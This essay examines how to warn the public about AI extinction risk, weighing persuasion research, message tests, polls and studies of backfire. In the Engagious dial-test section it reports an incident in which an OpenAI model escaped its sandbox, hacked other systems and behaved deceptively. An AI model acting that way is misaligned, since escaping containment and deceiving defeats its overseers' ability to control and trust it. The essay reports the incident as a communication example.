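Soares's starting point may also be more contested than he thinks, at least once it includes a call to stop. People who share the fear of AI disagree about what follows from it, so a speaker should expect strangers to disagree too. The participant who wrote from the 25% position compared "this should stop" with Iranian leftists' case against the Shah. They were right in a sense that his regime was ridiculous and should end, but a great deal depended on how it ended. Someone replied that many people who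 fear AI would want to stop if they could, but outsiders only hear them call stopping naive. One participant admitted making that mistake, but still objected to describing the situation as "unacceptable by any normal standards of risk management", because there is no normal standard for the future of humanity.

### Tiny chances and "we can all agree"

A speaker who argues that even a tiny chance of extinction matters can also lose the listener's trust. The speaker multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which sounds worth preventing. But the same calculation can justify demanding attention for almost anything, because imagining a bigger loss makes up for a smaller chance. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises you an astronomical reward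 for your wallet, and argues that even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth makes it a good deal.

The commenter who raised this problem under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quoted Jeremy Gillen's point that people often meet claims with crazy implications, such as conspiracy theories, get-rich-quick schemes and spiritual teachings, and that few have the time or expertise to evaluate them. On this account, a listener who shrugs has followed the arithmetic and recognised the argument as one of this kind. Another commenter was more cynical about similar remarks on Hacker News, a technology forum. They thought people there mainly wanted to attack effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and found the unlikelihood of an AI apocalypse a convenient way to do it. Better wording would do little to win over such critics.

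When Soares answered that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small, two people gave counterexamples. One recalled that Quintin Pope, who has written against Yudkowsky's arguments, put the chance of doom at around 1%. The other had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or lower. Still, 1% is far higher than one in a million, and it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who believes that figure can say "about one in a hundred" and let the listener decide whether that is a lot. Doing so passes Soares's own test, which is whether you have conveyed how dire the situation is as you perceive it. Saying "even if the chance is very small" is a poor substitute for giving the figure.

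One commenter noticed that Soares's courageous examples are "I" statements while his cowardly ones press for agreement, and heard "we can all agree" as "I've already decided you agree". Shlegeris's five kinds also suggest that the phrase would do harm mainly when it is false. Nearly everybody does agree that terrorists shouldn't have bioweapons, so the listener has nothing to resist. "We can all agree that superintelligence will probably kill us" would be much worse, because many listeners don't agree.

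The examples can't show which account is right, because their wording and content change together. A researcher would also have to test each wording with the other content, using "I think it would be bad if AI helped terrorists" and "we can all agree that this race is ridiculously risky".

Soares doesn't always give listeners that freedom himself. If someone is dismissive, he suggests asking what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't, and where they get their confidence. The question is fair, but someone who is only unsure could easily hear it as an order to be quiet.

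### What experiments on reactance found

Psychologists have studied this sort of pressure as a cause of reactance. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, anything in a message that seems to impose a behaviour or an opinion on people is likely to cause it. The review also reports that younger people show more reactance than older people, and that some people of any age are much quicker to resist than others.

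Researchers usually measure reactance with questionnaires. In a model by Dillard and Shen, it consists of anger and negative thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used Dillard and Shen's questions about threats to freedom, which ask whether a message "tried to make a decision for me", "tried to manipulate me" or "tried to pressure me". Someone who has just heard "anyone can see that AI will kill us" might well say yes to the first question.

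But those questions don't cover whether the speaker seems to think the listener is stupid, or seems out of touch or ideological, so they test a mechanism similar to Shlegeris's but not identical to it. The order of events may also differ. Shlegeris's listener starts to doubt the speaker and then holds back a question. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* instead treats disparaging the source as a possible result of reactance, so someone who feels pushed might recover a sense of freedom by deciding that the person pushing is a fool.

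The effects of wording in these experiments are mostly small. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* gave 1,350 people one of four messages about organ donation, which varied in how threatening their language was and whether they stressed gains or losses. On average, the more threatening language increased people's sense of a threat to their freedom by about 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary) and lowered the message's credibility by about 0.14. A difference of 0.13 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the more threatening language would feel the greater threat only about 54% of the time.

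Harsher language hardly changed anger or counter-arguing, even though people noticed the pressure. When the message stressed gains, the average anger score was 1.81 with the milder language and 1.82 with the harsher language. When it stressed losses, the scores were 2.00 and 1.98. People were slightly angrier when the message stressed losses, which suggests that framing affected anger more than language did.

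The effect on persuasion may be smaller still. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, which tested images and not wording, found that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived threat went with a rise of 0.38 to 0.49 in reactance. A rise of one standard deviation in reactance went with a fall of 0.21 to 0.52 in how effective people thought the message was. Multiplying the two largest figures gives about 0.25. If the same links held for organ donation, the harsher language would lower perceived effectiveness by at most 0.13 × 0.25 by this route, or about 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is too small for a campaigner to notice. This is a rough estimate from two unrelated studies, and the links are correlations, so people who disliked a message for other reasons may also have reported more threat.

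*Hotels re-explored*, a study of appeals to reuse hotel towels, reported a bigger difference. About 2,000 people each saw one of five appeals. The standard one, which used the phrase "you can show your respect for nature", provoked more reactance than a politer appeal about conserving resources. The paper puts the gap at 0.43 of a standard deviation, although its overall test implies no more than about 0.27 if the five groups were equal in size. It suggests that the standard wording annoyed people by implying that guests who don't comply have no respect for nature. Calling the danger of AI obvious similarly implies that people who doubt it can't see what is in front of them. But the appeals differed in other ways too, so the paper's explanation is only a suggestion.

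A more general reason for caution comes from *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, which re-analysed meta-analyses, or pooled results, of experiments comparing two versions of a message. For each type of change, it calculated the average effect and a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall. It concluded that such choices make little difference to persuasiveness and can't be counted on, even under conditions that are supposed to favour them.

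This counts against the expectation that a single message in the right tone will transform people's beliefs, whether the person who holds it sides with Soares or with Shlegeris. It counts less against Shlegeris's claim about conversation. Readers can't ask questions of a written appeal about organ donation, so an experiment with one can't show whether they would have liked to.

### Confidence, authority and humility

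Research on trust gives each man some support. *'Follow the science'* had British and American participants choose between descriptions of scientists that varied in eight ways, and measured how much each detail affected trust. Describing a scientist's work as high quality rather than low quality raised trust by 27 percentage points. Describing the scientist as "in touch" with everyday life and people like the participant, rather than not in touch, raised it by 14 points.

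The first result gives Soares a reason to worry about apologies, if an embarrassed speaker seems less competent. The second gives Shlegeris a reason to worry about speakers who seem out of touch with ordinary people. But participants read descriptions that told them how competent or in touch a scientist was. They didn't have to infer it from how the scientist talked, so neither result measures the effect of tone of voice.

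Humility might reduce one kind of distrust and increase another. *The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review, includes research on how asking questions affects trust. The researchers considered separately whether the person asking seemed competent and whether they seemed humble, and accounted for which of these qualities people had doubted beforehand. The same distinction makes sense for AI. "I could be wrong, what do you think?" might reassure someone who finds AI experts arrogant and unsettle someone who suspects the experts don't know what they are doing. Many of the studies in the review concern managers and their staff, who have much longer to judge each other than a voter has to judge a scientist on television.

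People can also admit uncertainty without sounding embarrassed. Someone who calmly says "I think there's about a one in four chance of this, and here is why" is uncertain about the future but shows no shame about the belief. Soares's warning about social cues is no reason to avoid a sentence like that, because he objects to people who answer an official with so much uncertainty that their alarm doesn't come across.

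Citing eminent people can also help or hurt. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a paper on patronising language in nutrition advice, reports that early research on reactance found that people reacted worse to sources that seemed more credible, though later findings have been inconsistent. It also argues that the more a message seems intended to correct people, the more threatened they feel. A list of Nobel laureates could therefore help persuade a listener who wonders whether the fear is fringe, but irritate one who thinks the speaker is using the names to win the argument.

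These experiments were about subjects such as food, organ donation, towels and pandemic science, not AI. Most of them concerned choices that people make for themselves, such as whether to eat less sugar. People outside the AI industry have no say in whether a company trains a more powerful AI. A warning about AI mostly puts pressure on their opinions, which may provoke less reactance than pressure on their diet.

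### One warning in three wordings

Suppose a speaker wants to tell a stranger that companies are trying to build AI smarter than any human, that they don't know how to control it, and that it could kill everyone. Here are three ways to say so:

- As obvious: "Companies are building something smarter than us that they can't control. Obviously it could kill everyone. Anyone who thinks about it for five minutes can see that."
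- As an apology: "Sorry, I know this sounds like science fiction. But companies are building something smarter than us that they can't control, and, well, it could kill everyone."
- As plain but open to challenge: "Companies are building something smarter than us that they can't control. I think it could kill everyone. Plenty of people disagree, so tell me which part sounds wrong to you."

| Account | Obvious | Apologetic | Plain but open |
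|---|---|---|---|
| Soares on social cues | Listeners take it seriously, unless the speaker condescends | Listeners learn that the belief is shameful | Listeners take it seriously |
| Shlegeris on what listeners believe | People who agree don't mind; doubters feel insulted and keep quiet | Listeners are less at ease with an unconfident speaker | Doubters explain their doubts |
| Reactance theory | Most pressure, so most resistance | Little pressure, so little resistance | Little pressure, so little resistance |

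Soares and Shlegeris would probably both choose the plain but open version, which resembles what Soares suggests saying to a senator. He would also object to the line about five minutes because it is condescending. The apologetic version is more useful for telling the accounts apart, because Soares expects it to do much worse than the open one, while reactance theory alone gives no reason to expect it to do worse. A researcher testing Shlegeris's account of the obvious version would have to ask people what they believed beforehand, because Shlegeris expects the damage to be among those who disagree or are unsure.

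Real speakers mix these wordings. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, opened his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* by describing it as "on the crazier end" and inviting objections. Soares could take that phrase as a signal that the idea is weird, and Shlegeris could take it as an honest sign that Christiano didn't expect everyone to agree. About five minutes in, a listener interrupted to ask whether Christiano pictured the AI as "little green men". Shlegeris had hoped for that sort of question at his own talk, though the listener might have asked it without that opening.

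An experiment on the three wordings would have to be large. If the true difference between two of them were 0.13 of a standard deviation, as with perceived threat in the organ donation study, a researcher would need about 930 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more to compare believers with doubters. It would also help to let participants reply to the speaker and count how many ask a question, since Shlegeris expects the word "obvious" to stop them from asking.

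## Whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms

Soares and Shlegeris argue about how to tell people that AI could kill everyone. Other advocates who share their fear would open with lost jobs or harm to children instead. Trippenbach and colleagues make a detailed case for this, arguing that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. They want campaigners to begin with harms people already recognise, then turn concern about those harms into rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Soares thinks substitute worries come across as evasive.

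### Why people might ignore talk of extinction

One of the three psychological explanations Trippenbach and colleagues give is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and playing down whatever reminded them. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then put them off. People who work on AI safety may not notice this, because they are unusual in having been moved to act by such warnings.

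People also have poor intuitions about exponential growth. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of voters, notes that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Suppose the limit today were one hour. Someone who expected it to grow by an hour every seven months would predict seven hours after three and a half years, but doubling would bring it to 64 hours. A scenario like AI 2027, in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic to someone who expects linear growth.

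The remaining explanation is that people engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* give people a picture of one, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that they also make it look like entertainment. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence opinion and policy, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was not abstract at the time, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

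Trippenbach and colleagues took these explanations from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested them on warnings about AI. The explanation based on avoidance of death doesn't fit their own results very well. Harm to children was one of their most successful themes, and people in their focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did moderately well. The explanation that people lack a personal reference point fits better. People may also think extinction is unlikely, and find a warning less compelling when they doubt it will come true.

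### How the message test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could. On 20 and 21 October 2025, people repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage is that it makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them.

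The 1,063 people each went through 15 rounds, or 15,945 in all, so each message appeared about 3,540 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message picked as most compelling 1,300 times and as least compelling 600 times would score 700 ÷ 3,540, or about +0.20. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

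Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored very well, and their scores were the most consistent, so the exact wording seemed to matter least for that theme. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

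Each theme had only three messages, so a single sentence can lower its average considerably. One message lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. In it, the speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The low score for existential risk also rests on only three sentences, and better-written ones might have scored higher.

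Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra at Blue State and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations. The centre's summary describes the paper as joint work by the three organisations. They want the public to press governments for rules on AI, including rules to prevent catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. They do have an interest in concluding that a well-designed public campaign would work.

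### What a ranking leaves out

In MaxDiff, every round produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must add up to zero. The total would be zero even if every message doubled the number of people willing to sign a petition, or if none had any effect. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the extinction messages made people more worried, left them unmoved or put them off.

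Forcing people to choose between dangers can also make a small difference in concern look large. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The same paper cites polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Most people say they are worried about each danger when pollsters ask about it separately, but extinction ranks lower when they have to choose.

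A March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post, recommends the trial. Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act on different AI harms. Saying you would act is easier than acting, but stated willingness is a better guide to action than a preference between sentences.

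Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the organisation also found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test this theme. Autonomous weapons kill people, much as AI does in the warnings about extinction, but they are easy to picture. If the finding holds up, campaigners may have more reason to avoid abstraction than to avoid talking about death.

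### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics have the opposite worry, that extinction warnings work too well and draw attention away from biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss speculative future systems than the harm their products do now. Hoes and Gilardi call the claim about attention the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

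Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read one of the sets of headlines described earlier, or none, and then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group.

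The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so the corrected P values are the ones to use.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | P | Corrected P |
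|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
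| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. In two studies, that result remained significant after correction on the five-point scale, but not on the ten-point scale. The effects on beliefs about immediate harms were mixed but mostly positive. In Study 1, people who read about extinction were also more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms.

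The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result in the table that supports the distraction hypothesis, and it just misses significance after correction. It did not replicate in the larger Study 3. The two results differ by more than chance would usually explain, so the set-up of the studies may have affected them. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated all the statements.

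The non-significant results in Study 3 don't prove that extinction headlines had no effect, but the P values give a rough upper limit on its size. Ratings of immediate harms could have fallen by at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales. Extinction headlines may distract some people slightly, but a large effect on the average reader is unlikely.

The experiments don't show whether extinction warnings distract journalists, lawmakers or people who fund research. Survey participants can worry about extinction and nearer harms at once, but these people have limited time and money, and an hour spent on a hearing about superintelligence can't be spent on one about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about signing a petition for responsible AI development, which might have shown whether the warnings affect action, but their short article concentrates on the three kinds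 of rating.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of it, whichever headlines they had read. This is consistent with the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues. Yet five headlines about extinction were enough to change what participants thought AI could do, so a danger's last place in a ranking is a poor guide to whether warnings about it will persuade people.

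### Recruiting people through other grievances

One campaigner's experience counts against leading with nearer harms. Under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a newcomer suggested starting with job losses, deepfakes and concentration of power, because people who saw those problems might then be more open to hearing about extinction. An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, replied that they used to think the same. They had compared it to the way people who become vegan for environmental reasons usually come to accept the moral ones.

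The organiser found it harder than expected to recruit people through concerns other than extinction. They persuaded the people running "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but "literally got zero uptake". A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser wasn't sure why, but concluded that extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything their own group does, and that even a successful copyright campaign would have taken the group in the wrong direction.

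PauseAI's later protest against Google DeepMind followed this approach. Protesters complained that DeepMind had broken safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul, but they gave extinction as a major reason to care in their signs, speeches and even a comic sketch.

The organiser had focused on artists and copyright, but other themes did better in the message test. Many artists want payment for their work or control over it, and they can get both without a pause in AI development. Nobody knows how many of the 80,000 members saw the posts. The episode shows that a shared dislike of AI companies isn't enough to recruit people, but parents or office workers might have responded differently.

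Artists did turn up when PauseAI tried a broader event. In early 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group whose co-founders include a founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Transformer reported a peak crowd of about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. The marchers included a musician and three picture-book authors and illustrators, and many people talked about data centres and water. The broader message may have raised turnout, but so might a second organiser with protest experience, or eight more months of news about AI.

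A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The group still focuses its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and brings conversations about data centres back to it. So people with other worries will join a group whose core message is about extinction. But the estimate gives little support to the idea that they soon come to see extinction as the main concern, since half of the recruits apparently have not.

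### What voters mean by losing control

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a volunteer canvasser's more hopeful account of talking to voters in person. The volunteer, who has canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, was working in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York who favoured AI safety rules. About 90% of the voters they spoke to stayed for the full conversation about AI, "in my language, on my terms". The volunteer had never seen an issue get such a response. Canvassers normally have to connect the candidate to whatever the voter already cares about.

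A critic replied that these voters weren't talking about existential risk. The critic argued that "losing control" of AI means something else to most people, who dislike how companies, employers and governments use AI and have no personal control over it. The critic compared reading their answers as concern about existential risk to a UFO enthusiast hearing that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and deciding that they believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are concerned that people keep believing in UFOs.

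The volunteer conceded part of this. They had not explained the full argument or asked anyone to rank extinction above unemployment. They had told voters that "we could lose control over it" and that companies were moving too fast and didn't know how their own systems worked. The voters' response surprised the volunteer, who in 2025 would have expected to hear that AI was a word predictor or a bubble. The volunteer also thought people didn't need to agree on the exact danger to campaign together, just as UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both campaign for better telescopes.

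That is a good answer for someone collecting votes, because Bores gets the same vote from a person who fears Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, as from one who fears their employer. The critic's objection still applies for someone trying to spread understanding of extinction risk, until a canvasser asks voters what they think losing control would look like. Another commenter found that ordinary people's main questions were whether AI would take their job and whether it would take over the world, so at least some voters probably have both in mind.

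The 90% figure also needs some caution because it comes from the memory of one volunteer, who was mostly speaking to college-educated voters, and covers only people willing to stop and talk. Other volunteers who cared about AI safety had similar results, but as far as the author knew, none of them used explicit language about existential risk. This suggests that people were responding largely to the subject of AI rather than to that language.

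### Raising salience

Persuading voters that AI might kill them does not reliably make them vote on the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

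People who think extinction is likely but rank it below the price of food may think it is far off or that nothing can be done, or they may have given a quick answer to a strange question. If newly persuaded voters behaved like those who already believe AI could end humanity, persuading another 10% of voters might add only about 1% to the number who vote on the issue.

Warnings about jobs look more promising. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. That month, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. Worry about jobs and the importance of AI seem to have grown together, but these figures don't show that one caused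 the other, since people were also hearing more about AI in general.

People seem to worry about jobs in general more than about their own. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer openings because of AI and 77% that whole industries would disappear, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. Oddly, fewer (52%) were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason, even though that includes AI. Mentioning AI apparently makes losing a job sound worse. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that a danger has to feel personal before people care about it.

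Concern about jobs still has to lead to politics, and in the focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues it rarely did. Blue Rose Research recommends making the political link explicit. One of its sample videos combines a prediction of mass job losses with the promise of a guaranteed new job, paid for by corporations. In experiments on more than a thousand videos, those about AI and economic fairness increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. These experiments are better evidence of persuasion than a ranking, but they measure support for a party, and a voter who likes the promise of a guaranteed job may never think about superintelligence.

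### Winning support for a particular law

Advocates may not need to talk about extinction to win support for many safety laws. AIPI found that voters preferred mandatory to voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models by nearly three to one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held in July and August. Whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, participants supported six proposals, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

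The wording of a proposal mattered more to conservatives than the fear behind it. They accepted specific measures much more readily than "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them. An advocate of compulsory testing might therefore do better to explain who would run the tests than to argue about how likely extinction is.

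Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by nearer harms will also reduce bigger dangers. A public outcry over chatbots and suicide could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They admit that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots, or that companies could dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

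Whether a law prompted by nearer harms also reduces the risk of extinction depends on its details. An age limit does nothing about a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. A test that lawmakers design after a teenager's suicide would probably check how a chatbot answers someone in distress, and a model could pass it while being able to copy itself or break into other computers. For a bill to cover both dangers, someone who understands extinction risk has to be involved in writing it.

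Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears a popular movement would end up dropping extinction risk, because the demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, don't always make good policy. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer harms, so Hoes and Gilardi's results on extinction headlines don't address his concern. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and organised groups will shape them. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates "have to take side roads" to reach that subject.

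Leading with nearer harms stops being useful if the proposed law is a complete halt to AI development. The canvasser for Bores thought that a halt now would cause a recession, and that a serious movement for one would split people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction. Both groups can support testing and audits. But a worker who joined to protect their income has a good reason to oppose a measure they expect to put them out of work, unless they also believe the alternative could be much worse.

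### Making extinction risk understandable

Engagious tested a single message that moved from nearer harms to extinction. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. The researchers expected the familiar problems to give the speaker enough credibility to raise the stranger ones.

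In the first round, the script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full details of a real incident came out. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers replaced the warnings from company heads with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

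The incident had much of what Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings lack. It was recent and concrete, and people could follow it without understanding exponential growth. Participants also started to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look like fantasy, but in this case the films may have helped people understand a real event.

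However, the improvement may not all be due to the incident, because the script also changed in other ways between the two rounds. The second version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which might have made sceptics more receptive on its own. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the effect, and focus groups are too small to represent the country.

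The tests also don't show that nearer harms have to come first. The researchers began with that theory, and they don't report giving any group a message that opened with the escaped model or one that left out jobs and children. Opening with the escaped model might have worked just as well. The first round does suggest that starting with familiar harms isn't enough to make catastrophe believable, at least to conservatives. They had heard about jobs, children and data centres and still wanted a better reason to fear catastrophe than the word of the people building AI.

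## What people believe after hearing the arguments: experiments and the backfire question

The script that Engagious first played to conservatives failed to convince them that AI could cause a catastrophe, but nothing suggests that it made them less worried than before. A message that backfires is worse than one that only fails to persuade, because it leaves the speaker worse off than saying nothing. The belief that unwelcome messages often backfire comes mostly from research on other subjects, and it has held up badly.

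### The backfire effect in politics

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave American students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and added a correction to some of them. In one article, President George W. Bush said that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 36% of those who read only the claim agreed with it, compared with 67% of those who also read the correction. In another test, conservatives who read that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did.

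Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people defend a threatened belief by thinking up arguments for it, and can end up with more reasons to hold it than they started with. But their two experiments had only 130 and 197 participants, so the results for conservatives depend on a few dozen students. The backfire among conservatives as a whole also disappeared when they repeated the Iraq test some months later with slightly different wording.

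Larger studies then failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose issues that divide Americans along party lines, where backfire should be most likely, but no correction caused it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, is more relevant to warnings because it tested evidence and arguments about what the government should do. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign of backfire even among people who initially disagreed with what they were shown.

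Small studies can easily show a backfire effect that isn't real, especially if researchers look at many kinds of people separately. Suppose a message has no effect on anyone, and a researcher tests it in 20 separate groups, such as young men or retired women. By the usual standard of statistical significance, each group has a 2.5% chance of seeming to move the wrong way. The chance that at least one group does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

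Nyhan himself now thinks backfire is rare. In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement fades and politicians keep repeating the false claims. He had also run experiments with Reifler, Porter and Wood that corrected claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters accepted the corrections to some extent, but they liked him as much as before. People warning about AI should probably worry less about backfire than about listeners accepting the argument and then forgetting it, or accepting it and voting as they would have anyway.

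Nyhan and Reifler's explanation also gives less reason to expect backfire on AI than on tax cuts, because it requires listeners to hold a belief that matters to their political side. Few people have that kind of loyalty to the view that AI is safe, though that could change if one party adopted the warnings. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, conclude that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

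### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because people who warn about it also predict disaster on a scale that is hard to picture. The best-known evidence that such warnings backfire is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). In the first of their two experiments, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve, became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire ending.

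Feinberg and Willer's explanation was that a catastrophe that kills innocent people contradicts a belief in a just world, and that people can keep the belief by doubting the catastrophe. In their second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that made the world seem either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about global warming. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical about global warming afterwards.

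If this is right, "everyone dies" should work especially badly on people who strongly believe the world is just, since small children would die along with the engineers. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI. The climate evidence is also thin, because both experiments were small and the effect appeared in a particular kind of person.

A much larger study found that the best message depended on what the researchers measured. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging people to take climate change seriously, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change seem closer to people's own lives raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Having people write a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Material meant to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to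 share information the most, by 12.1%. None of the methods increased how much of a tedious task people would do to get trees planted, and several reduced it.

Of the 11 interventions, the distressing material did most to increase social media posts, and none increased tree planting. The fall in tree planting looks like backfire, but some people may have been tired after the earlier part of the study. The benefits were also largely limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change, which is closer to polarisation without backfire.

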